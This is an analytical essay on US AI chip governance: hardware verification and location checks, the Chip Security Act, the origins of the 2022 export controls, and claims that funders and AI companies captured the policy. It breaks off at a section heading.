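An inspector can examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 10,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. A random sample of 50 chips would include none of those 1,000 only about once in 200 inspections, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005.

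A verified record could show how much computation a run took, whether the training data included something forbidden, and how the model performed on safety tests at each stage. But owners might still tamper with their chips, and nobody had an efficient and reliable way to confirm that a developer had not invented a training record. The scheme also covered only a model's training, not its later use.

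In January 2024 CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They pointed out that many of the necessary features already existed. iPhones contain hardware that blocks unauthorized software, and Google uses similar features to check its data centre chips for tampering. Such features could make an AI chip report accurately on itself, or keep it from running at full speed without a current licence. They acknowledged that the features would need to be much more secure if the chip's owner was a determined opponent.

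The CNAS report presented these mechanisms as a way to manage risks to American national security, and enforcing export controls was one of their main uses. Fist and Heim had also worked together on how Chinese firms evaded those controls. The mechanisms could still be used for verification between rivals, but officials now had a reason to want them even without an agreement with China.

### What a location check can show

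A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so

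maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip over fibre in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. Even the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre, or about 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

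An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one. It needs trusted servers in many places, and it works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a reply within 2 milliseconds to a server there would not prove which country the chip was in. Smugglers who managed to extract a chip's key could also leave a small device holding the key in Malaysia and move the chip to Shanghai.

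Even a perfect location check would show very little about how someone was using a chip. It could not distinguish a Malaysian bank from a Chinese AI company renting the same chips, or a video recommender from a model designed to find software flaws. In Shavit's scheme, it would help only to track who has the chips, and would not provide the fingerprints and training records that would show what the chips had done.

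### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version. Both are Republicans, but the bill also had support from Democrats, including Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gave Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted an exported chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) describes timing signals as only one of about four options and says Commerce could choose regular inspections or inventories instead, though Rehman had no legal training. A company could also comply without new hardware. Rehman sensibly objected that owners who know when an inspector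 is coming can hide the evidence, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

Industry opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) recounts that Foster later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, it had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. A year later, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

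By July 2026 members of Congress were trying to add the bill and two other China measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding the three bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last the plan needed. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators dropped a different chip measure from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

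### How the two cases compare

| | Training reports | Chip location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | The Biden White House, with drafting help from RAND | Members of Congress from both parties |
| Legal authority | An executive order under the Defense Production Act | A new law, if Congress passes the defence bill |
| Survival by December 2026 | Revoked after less than 15 months, though similar thresholds exist in other laws | Not yet law, but likely to pass |
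| Who has to comply | American developers and owners of large clusters | Companies that export advanced AI chips |
| Distance from the original aim | Fairly short: officials would learn about dangerous abilities but could not act on them | Long: officials would learn where a chip is, but not what it does |

Supporters of verified training could reasonably see location checks as a first step. Some versions would put secret keys in chips and create offices with the expertise to use them. The 2025 bill also asked the Commerce and Defense departments to study further security mechanisms. But Commerce could satisfy the later version with inspections and inventories, which would do little to develop the technology Shavit's proposal needed.

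Location checks could also make an agreement with China harder. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, and Nvidia denied that they did. Shavit's scheme works only if both governments trust the same hardware, and China has less reason to trust chips whose security features first appeared as a way to enforce American export controls.

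The contrast between the two cases does not prove that measures survive only if they target China. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and the Trump administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which was largely about security. Identity checks for cloud customers are a better comparison, because Egan and Heim gave both safety and security reasons for the same measure. The Trump administration's November 2026 rule on remote access made operators of data centres abroad responsible for knowing how much computing power they supplied to Chinese companies, but it did not require American cloud companies to report large training runs by American customers.

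## How much of the policy the experts caused

If the government mainly adopted the parts of compute governance that helped it against China, it might have restricted chips whoever was advising it. Four explanations of the October 2022 controls differ over what would have happened without the network:

- Goal: the experts persuaded officials that computing power would decide which country led in AI, so officials came to want China as far behind as possible. Without the experts, they would have settled for a smaller lead.
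- Instrument: officials already wanted to hold China back, and the experts showed them which chips and machines to restrict. Without the experts, they would have pursued the same aim with cruder or weaker measures.
- Rivalry: competition with China had become so intense that any administration would have imposed similar controls at about the same time.
- Chokepoints: officials had got used to exploiting supply chains that the United States and its allies dominated. They would have turned to chips because the leverage was there, whatever they believed about AI.

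More than one of these explanations can be true, because the policy's purpose, list of goods, legal method and date may each have had a different cause.

### The Huawei and SMIC precedents

In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei from factories outside the United States, arguing that these goods were not American exports. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the result was "a humbling experience". In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which let it stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to block ASML's most advanced machines.

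Before anyone from CSET joined the Biden White House, the US government had cut a Chinese company off from foreign chips, restricted a Chinese factory's access to tools and extended American law to factories in Taiwan. It turned to the foreign direct product rule because its first attempt had failed, and it did not need a think tank to identify that failure. This is good evidence for both the rivalry and the chokepoint explanations.

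But these measures give some idea of what the government would have done without the network, and they were much narrower than the 2022 controls. They applied only to listed companies, so an unlisted Chinese internet company could still buy Nvidia's best AI chips. The Trump administration also licensed some sales to Huawei and SMIC for older consumer products, as Rasser and Wolf point out in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022).

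Doug O'Laughlin, president of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises of October 2022 was that the United States would not sell AI chips to China at all. He follows the industry closely and had seen what happened to Huawei and SMIC, so if he did not expect a ban on AI chips, it was probably not the obvious next step.

### Military computing and the wider contest with China

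An official who cared only about weapons also had reasons to want new controls in 2022. One part of the October rule restricted the supply of foreign-made goods to 28 Chinese companies that had supported military supercomputing. Rasser and Wolf mention press reports around that time about alarming developments in China's nuclear arsenal and hypersonic weapons. They also note that the United States and its allies had long refused to help China build the most powerful supercomputers.

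Fear of military computing could explain the controls' country-wide scope too. Shell companies had gotten around the 2015 ban on selling Intel processors to a Chinese military university, and a country-wide limit is an obvious remedy. Rasser and Wolf say the administration treated China's ability to make advanced chips as a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". The supercomputer limits of the 1990s had also applied to whole countries. The country-wide scope is therefore weak evidence of the network's influence.

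Jake Sullivan's strategy covered much more than chips. According to Chivvis and Hsia's history for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Biden's officials believed they were in a "decisive decade", in which AI, quantum computing and biotechnology would give large advantages to whichever country mastered them first. Sullivan called his approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies. The administration also secured about $52 billion for the American chip industry and, in August 2023, restricted American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Even with different advisers, Sullivan would probably have wanted some restrictions on technology, though not necessarily on AI chips.

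His new aim of "as large of a lead as possible" could have had two origins. Chivvis and Hsia attribute it to the argument about combining older chips, which came from people who thought about training runs. Rasser and Wolf thought the old policy of keeping China a few generations behind was becoming untenable because China was spending so heavily on its own technology and sharing civilian advances with its armed forces. An official could have reached that conclusion without any interest in AI.

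Congress had more influence on the controls after October 2022 than before. Its main chip law that year, which Biden signed in August, subsidized American factories. When the controls came out in October, both parties welcomed them, and many Republicans wanted stricter ones. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman Michael McCaul, criticized BIS for "too often" putting the commercial interests of individual companies before national security. This pressure helps explain why BIS kept tightening the rules, but not why the administration first wrote them.

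China's reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan can explain at most the timing of the controls, since Biden had already approved them. Rasser and Wolf instead emphasize the imminent release of Nvidia's H100, which gave officials a reason to act that autumn regardless of Pelosi's visit.

### A habit of using chokepoints

The political scientist Henry Farrell studies how governments turn economic networks into weapons. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, he describes a "New Washington Consensus" that competition with China matters above all else, that AGI is near, that the first country to build it will probably win, and that control over chips is America's great advantage. Farrell calls Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who led NSCAI, the most important author of this consensus. He also credits CSET with connecting arguments about AGI with research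 on supply chains.

Only the last of the four beliefs is about a chokepoint. If officials had simply acquired a habit of using chokepoints, we would expect them to have used them for purposes unrelated to AI as well. They did so in 2022, for example, when the Biden administration used the foreign direct product rule against Russia.

A clearer example came in May 2025, after Biden's advisers had left. China had suspended exports of rare earths, minerals needed for powerful magnets, and the Trump administration retaliated by restricting exports of chip design software. The Wire China reported that BIS staff had no part in drafting the measure. The administration lifted the restrictions in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some sales.

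A government can therefore find a chokepoint without specialists. But the Trump administration traded this one away for minerals, while Khan and Flynn had wanted controls on chipmaking tools that would keep China dependent for many years. The habit of using chokepoints explains why officials found controls attractive, but not why Biden's team aimed them at AI and refused to bargain them away.

Farrell also quotes interviews by the journalist Graham Webster in which several people who served under Biden recalled a belief that AI was approaching an inflection point. Some officials thought a self-improving system might be close. Farrell guesses that this possibility mattered most, because a country whose AI could keep improving itself would hardly need the leverage it had given up over China. These interviews strengthen the case that the network supplied part of the goal, but they have the same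 weakness as the Carnegie interviews, because officials gave them years after the decision.

### Timing, wording, access and distinctive features

Khan and Flynn published the network's proposal for controlling chipmaking tools in April 2020, when the government had blocked little beyond ASML's most advanced machines. The Biden administration adopted a version of it two and a half years later. Their paper advised waiting to restrict AI chips, but the government decided to restrict both at once after Khan and his colleagues had joined it. A reader of the published papers alone could therefore have predicted the tool controls fairly well but the chip controls badly. The experts seem to have had their largest effect as officials, because they could revise their views and still write the policy.

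The official reasons for the rule, such as weapons design and surveillance, are weak evidence of its origins. CSET had raised similar dangers in its papers, but so had many other people in Washington. The rule's technical terms are better evidence. The first limit included the speed of a chip's links to other chips, which someone worried about a single chip inside a missile would have had little reason to include.

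Even this kind of evidence gets weaker over time. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the remote access rule as meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). That wording sounds more like an AI researcher's than anything in BIS's reasons for the 2022 rule, but Biden's advisers had left office almost two years earlier, and by then officials in Washington didn't need a specialist to explain why training mattered.

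The experts undisputedly had access to decision-makers, but that doesn't show they caused the policy, because Sullivan, who backed their plan, may have wanted something like it from the start. The president also accepted the team's advice over objections from the Treasury, Commerce and Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, which is stronger evidence that the experts influenced the decision. The cost to Nvidia was smaller than its lobbyists had warned. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

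### After the specialists left

The second Trump administration removed much of the expertise behind the controls, a situation one former official compared to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". In April 2025 Trump dismissed David Feith, whom he had appointed a few months earlier to Tarun Chhabra's former NSC post. The administration later replaced Feith's whole directorate with a supply chain security team. In July the State Department closed the office that helped coordinate its chip and AI policy. BIS lost at least 30 per cent of its export control policy and licensing staff.

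In the same months, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gained direct access to the president. Trump defended sales of the H20 in August by calling the chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that his defense closely resembled Nvidia's private talking points. The administration had reversed its own restriction on the H20 that summer, and in January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the much faster H200.

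Huang's access and the loss of specialists could each have caused this loosening, and they are hard to separate because they happened together. But in August 2025 BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment by requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to supply their own factories in China. If the loss of expertise had been the main cause, these controls should have weakened too, because they are at least as technical. The government loosened the controls on Nvidia's products while tightening those on equipment, which suggests that Huang's access mattered more.

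But Trump also had different aims from Biden. He wanted a trade agreement with China, which could use its hold over rare earths to punish new restrictions. His AI adviser, David Sacks, wanted other countries to build on American chips and thought Biden's rules had made that harder. Given these priorities, Trump might have approved H20 sales to China even if a full staff of specialists had advised against it.

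The new policy kept some parts of the old one. In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required companies that wanted to export chips to China to list the customers who would use them remotely from China, Russia and six other places. This resembles the customer checks Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. The loosening had little commercial effect at first. H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

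### The Nvidia scandal of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. US officials suspected Megaspeed of helping Nvidia chips reach China. Four days later BIS issued its rule on remote access to AI chips, and a week after that it moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred.

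The government tightened the controls after Nvidia's political standing collapsed, even though Biden's specialists had not returned. This again suggests that Nvidia's influence did more to loosen the controls than the loss of expertise did. The comparison is far from perfect, though, because Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

The scandal probably affected the rule's date more than its content. The rule is 132 pages long, and officials are unlikely to have written it in four days. BIS had promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule a year and a half earlier, and the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the new rule "long-awaited". The Taiwan crisis of August 2022 had much the same effect on a policy that was nearly ready.

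Other things changed in the same month. Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that he often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings. Journalists had reported that Commerce ignored smuggling, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick needed to show that he was acting. Republicans had just done badly in the midterm elections.

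Congress had begun to act before the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March. By September, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include the Senate version in the defence bill. The scandal made these measures more likely to pass. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His group campaigns on AI safety, so his estimate may be optimistic.

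This evidence supports the rivalry explanation for the direction of policy since 2022. Both parties wanted tighter controls, and continued to want them without the original experts in the White House. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, attributes the tightening to China hawks and to leading AI companies that want protection from competition. The claim about AI companies fits Anthropic better than its rivals. Roll Call reports that industry groups representing the major AI companies lobbied hard against the bills, with Anthropic the notable exception. OpenAI and Google belong to a trade association that asked Congress to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill.

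The Treasury, which had led the opposition to the controls in 2022, wrote the remote access rule with the NSC. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Yet the rule measures computing power in TPP, the unit that BIS adopted in 2023. Haas expected this kind of lasting influence, but it is modest, since officials can use the same unit to loosen or tighten a control.

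### Whether the experts revised their advice

The success of DeepSeek's V3 model looked like evidence that, by Haas's test, should make experts withdraw from the debate, but the best-known members of the compute network stayed in it. In 2025 Saif Khan was still defending the controls he had helped design. When Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its next chip, the B300, Khan said unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". Lennart Heim, then at RAND, pointed out that the chip would outperform the H100 even at half its normal performance. Chris McGuire was still arguing for the controls in 2026.

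They did not necessarily fail Haas's test, because DeepSeek's use of American chips that were still legal could equally mean that the first controls had been too loose. Khan had also changed his mind before, about selling AI chips to civilian buyers in China. That shows flexibility, but he moved towards stricter controls, and the test is about movement in the opposite direction.

A more serious problem is that supporters of the controls could use opposite forecasts to reach the same conclusion. In 2022 Rasser and Wolf considered the argument that the United States should wait, because the computation needed for the largest models was doubling about every 10 months and American leverage would grow with it. They replied that such forecasts were unreliable, and that the United States should use its leverage now because researchers might soon reduce it by finding methods that needed much less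 computation. After DeepSeek showed how much a company could do with less computation, McGuire argued that the shortage of chips would hold China back more as AI systems grew. Each argument is sensible by itself, but if rising and falling needs for computation both support the controls, it is hard to say what evidence would count against them.

The network would be easier to judge if its members had said in 2022 how far behind they expected China to be by 2026. GLM-5, with its Chinese chips, is harder for them to explain than DeepSeek's model. Sebastian Mallaby, who had supported the controls from outside government, has publicly changed his mind. The policy's designers have not passed Haas's test, but the evidence against them is not yet strong enough to say they failed it.

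### Which parts to credit to the experts

| Part of the policy | Credit to the experts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wish to hold back China's chip industry | Little | The Huawei and SMIC measures came first |
| The foreign direct product rule | Little | Officials had already used it against Huawei |
| Controls on tools for all advanced Chinese factories | Substantial | Khan and Flynn proposed a detailed version in 2020, though the government had begun with ASML and SMIC |
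| The ban on selling the best AI chips to civilian buyers | Most | The earlier measures did not include one, and the team won approval over the Treasury's objections |
| The aim of the largest possible lead | Shared | Their argument about training fitted Sullivan's wider strategy |
| The date | Some | They wanted to act early, but the H100 and the Taiwan crisis affected the timing |
| Tighter controls since 2025 | Little, apart from the technical measures | Congress and the Nvidia scandal did more |

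The instrument explanation fits best overall, though part of the goal explanation also applies to AI chips. On their own, rivalry and the habit of using chokepoints would probably have led to some further controls on chipmaking tools by 2023 or 2024, perhaps still applied company by company, but probably not to a China-wide ban on AI chips in October 2022.

Without the experts, a ban might still have come later. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls, and AI soon became a major political subject. Even an administration with different advisers would have had reasons to look at who was buying Nvidia's chips. The experts' clearest effect was probably to bring the ban forward by a year or two. In that time, Chinese companies might otherwise have bought large numbers of H100s.

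## Capture by funders, companies and government

If the experts brought the ban on AI chips forward by a year or two, it matters whose interests they served. Some critics suspect they served those of a donor and an AI company. That would be capture, which means steering public policy, or the advice behind it, away from its public purpose.

Capture could have happened in several ways. A funder can pay for research and training that spread its own views. A company can press officials for rules that help it or hurt its rivals. A government agency can influence what experts recommend because they depend on it for contracts, classified information and jobs.

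### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his paper, but people came to identify the idea with him. He thought an industry might want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that affect substitutes or complementary products, and fixed prices.

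One of Stigler's examples was trucking. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance business from American railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where the average railway haul was longer and trucks were less of a threat.

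Stigler thought that a regulation's true purpose could be deduced from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected that almost any regulation benefits someone, so a search for winners will always find some. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards a special interest;
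- show that the special interest intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss compare weak claims of capture to a murder case in which witnesses saw the victim argue with his son a few days before the killing. The police would have good reason to question the son, but no court should convict him on that evidence. They admit that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, because intent is hard to prove.

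They also treat capture as a matter of degree. When capture is weak, a special interest has made a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. When it is strong, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket, an online magazine, looking for it in the laws Congress has passed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows controls that protect national security or further foreign policy. But it also directs the government to consider their economic cost and treats American leadership in technology as part of national security, so both Nvidia and supporters of strict chip controls can cite it.

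### The money behind the think tanks

The case against Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has four premises:

1. Open Philanthropy paid for the institutions where the experts worked.
2. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.
3. People from those institutions entered government and worked on the chip controls.
4. The controls favoured Anthropic.

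The first three claims are true and the fourth is plausible. But all four could also be true of a policy that officials adopted for good reasons, so establishing capture requires evidence of what the donor or the company did.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy's own records add up to about $102 million: the founding grant of $55 million, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. Other donors gave much less. In 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million for CSET's CyberAI programme, which Ben Buchanan directed (*Georgetown University*).

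CSET has said that it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. The foundation that funded it wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny left, which gave CSET a reason to care what the foundation thought. But Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, and the foundation still granted CSET $38.9 million five months later. The foundation had also warned against the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority, so it would have had little reason to pay for Jake Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead over China.

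The *Examiner* itself pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them, and Matheny was worried about the risks of new technologies before he received any money for CSET. These are good reasons to doubt that donors dictated the experts' opinions. The concern about influence remains, because a foundation that spends heavily on people with one set of views makes those people easier to find when officials need staff.

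Open Philanthropy publicly acknowledged that it wanted to influence policy. It has spent more than $580 million on AI safety, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. In 2024 its chief executive wrote that without its grantees, "policymakers would have been slower to act". To call this capture, Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that the foundation meant to turn policy away from the public interest.

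Some critics think Open Philanthropy's priorities helped large AI companies, whatever its motives. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. She also feared that licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network supported, would entrench the largest companies. Open Philanthropy replied that such rules would burden those companies most, since smaller developers would not be building models dangerous enough to need a licence. This is mainly a disagreement about which risks matter, so it can't be settled by examining the foundation's accounts.

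### Whether Anthropic had a part in the controls

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Khan and Flynn had published their plan for controls on chipmaking tools in April 2020, before Anthropic existed. Neither their paper nor CSET's founding grant could have been meant to help the company.

The ban on selling AI chips to civilian buyers is a harder case because the White House team developed it in 2021, when Anthropic was new and the team had informal contacts with leading AI companies. But the critics have produced no evidence that Anthropic asked for the ban.

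The controls may still have helped Anthropic, because Chinese competitors found it harder to get the best chips. This would be an example of the barriers to competitors that Stigler described. But the controls would also have helped every other American developer, and industry groups representing most of those developers lobbied against later chip bills. A company's investors don't reliably predict its policy positions either. Nvidia now backs Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic still supports restrictions on Nvidia's sales.

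The *Examiner* noted that Anthropic had urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the export controls, and wrote that the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The rescinded rule was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The 2022 controls, which Buchanan had helped to design, stayed in force with later revisions. Because the article does not distinguish between the two, Anthropic's lobbying in 2025 looks like evidence about a decision made three years earlier, when the company had barely begun.

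Moskovitz told *Politico* in 2023 that he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety and would put any returns into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stood to gain personally, but the transfer came long after the controls did, and the charity now benefits if Anthropic does well.

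This connection will probably become closer. Anthropic's value rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion a little over a year later. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for much of the new giving. Funders of research on chip controls may soon include many shareholders in a company that lobbies for those controls.

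### Borrowed staff and Senator Cruz's letters

Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House from Georgetown's CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and non-profit groups. The *Examiner* obtained documents showing that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and that the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers, rather than Open Philanthropy, therefore paid for his White House work.

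Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. Nobody has shown that he broke a rule. But the public learned the details through a freedom of information request, about five years after his appointment. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. Open Philanthropy published its grants to CSET, but there was no similar disclosure of the appointments.

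Senator Ted Cruz raised this gap in July 2024, when he wrote to the Commerce Department and three other agencies asking them to name the borrowed staff who worked on AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he claimed that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy "from the inside". The full text of one letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) shows that he based this claim mostly on press reports and was writing about Biden's executive order on AI, not the chip controls.

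The same letter mentions a report that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had funded his associates' jobs in the White House science office. Schmidt had led NSCAI, which recommended the controls on chipmaking equipment, so concerns about donors' influence apply to him too.

In September Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's role in drafting the order, and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. This was wrong, since most of its money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had failed to register as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024). He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British organization where some of the compute researchers worked.

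### Fellows in Congress and at BIS

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. *Politico* reported that by October 2023 fellows were working for three senators who led on AI legislation, and at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that might benefit their backers.

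Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. In a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said that the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

The fellowships began too late to shape the White House strategy of 2021, but they could have affected later chip policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found one fellow who had researched export controls at BIS and another who had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would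 have given American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on it.

This shows that the network had access, but not that anyone directed the fellows. Horizon had placed people in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot argued that Congress needs its own permanent experts, partly to resist corporate lobbying. Without such experts, a member who refuses a donor-funded fellow may have to rely more on companies for technical advice.

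### October 2023 and later jobs at Anthropic

The links between funder, company and policy were closest a year after the first controls. Matheny was by then president of RAND. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April, $10 million for biosecurity work in May and $10.5 million in October (described in its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Matheny could decide how to spend all of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April and October grants, had also investigated the main CSET grants for the foundation. By October he sat on Anthropic's four-member board.

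Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* announced in September 2023 that Matheny was also one of five trustees of a body that would eventually choose most of the company's directors. In October, he told a meeting at RAND that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming executive action. BIS revised the chip controls that month, and Biden signed his order on AI at the end of it.

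Anthropic's trustees had no financial interest in the company, and Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had none either. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position and that its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Matheny left the trust in December to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. These points are a good answer to the claim that Matheny or Muehlhauser stood to profit, but they are less reassuring about loyalty, because someone who helps to govern a company may come to think its success is good for the world.

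Biden's order would have made Anthropic report its largest training runs and safety tests, while smaller developers below the threshold had no such duty, so it is doubtful that the order favoured the company.

Tarun Chhabra, who led the NSC's work on export controls, later became Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). Carpenter and Moss mention a similar case, in which a telecommunications regulator made several decisions that suited the industry and a commissioner soon left to work for a company it regulated. They thought capture was plausible there but unproven. Capture is less plausible for Chhabra and the 2022 controls, because he started planning them when Anthropic was a few months old and did not leave the NSC until 2025.

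Others have made similar moves. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company (Fortune, 2025). Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, became an Anthropic trustee. In August 2026 Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had recently led the Carnegie Endowment, which published the most detailed history of the controls.

These appointments matter more for future policy than as an explanation of why the government restricted chips in 2022. Some of the people best qualified to judge the controls now work for Anthropic, which wants to keep the controls in place. Its planned sale of shares to the public could make hundreds of its employees millionaires. If new evidence weakened the case for the controls, an expert in that position would have more to lose by admitting it.

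### Security agencies as clients

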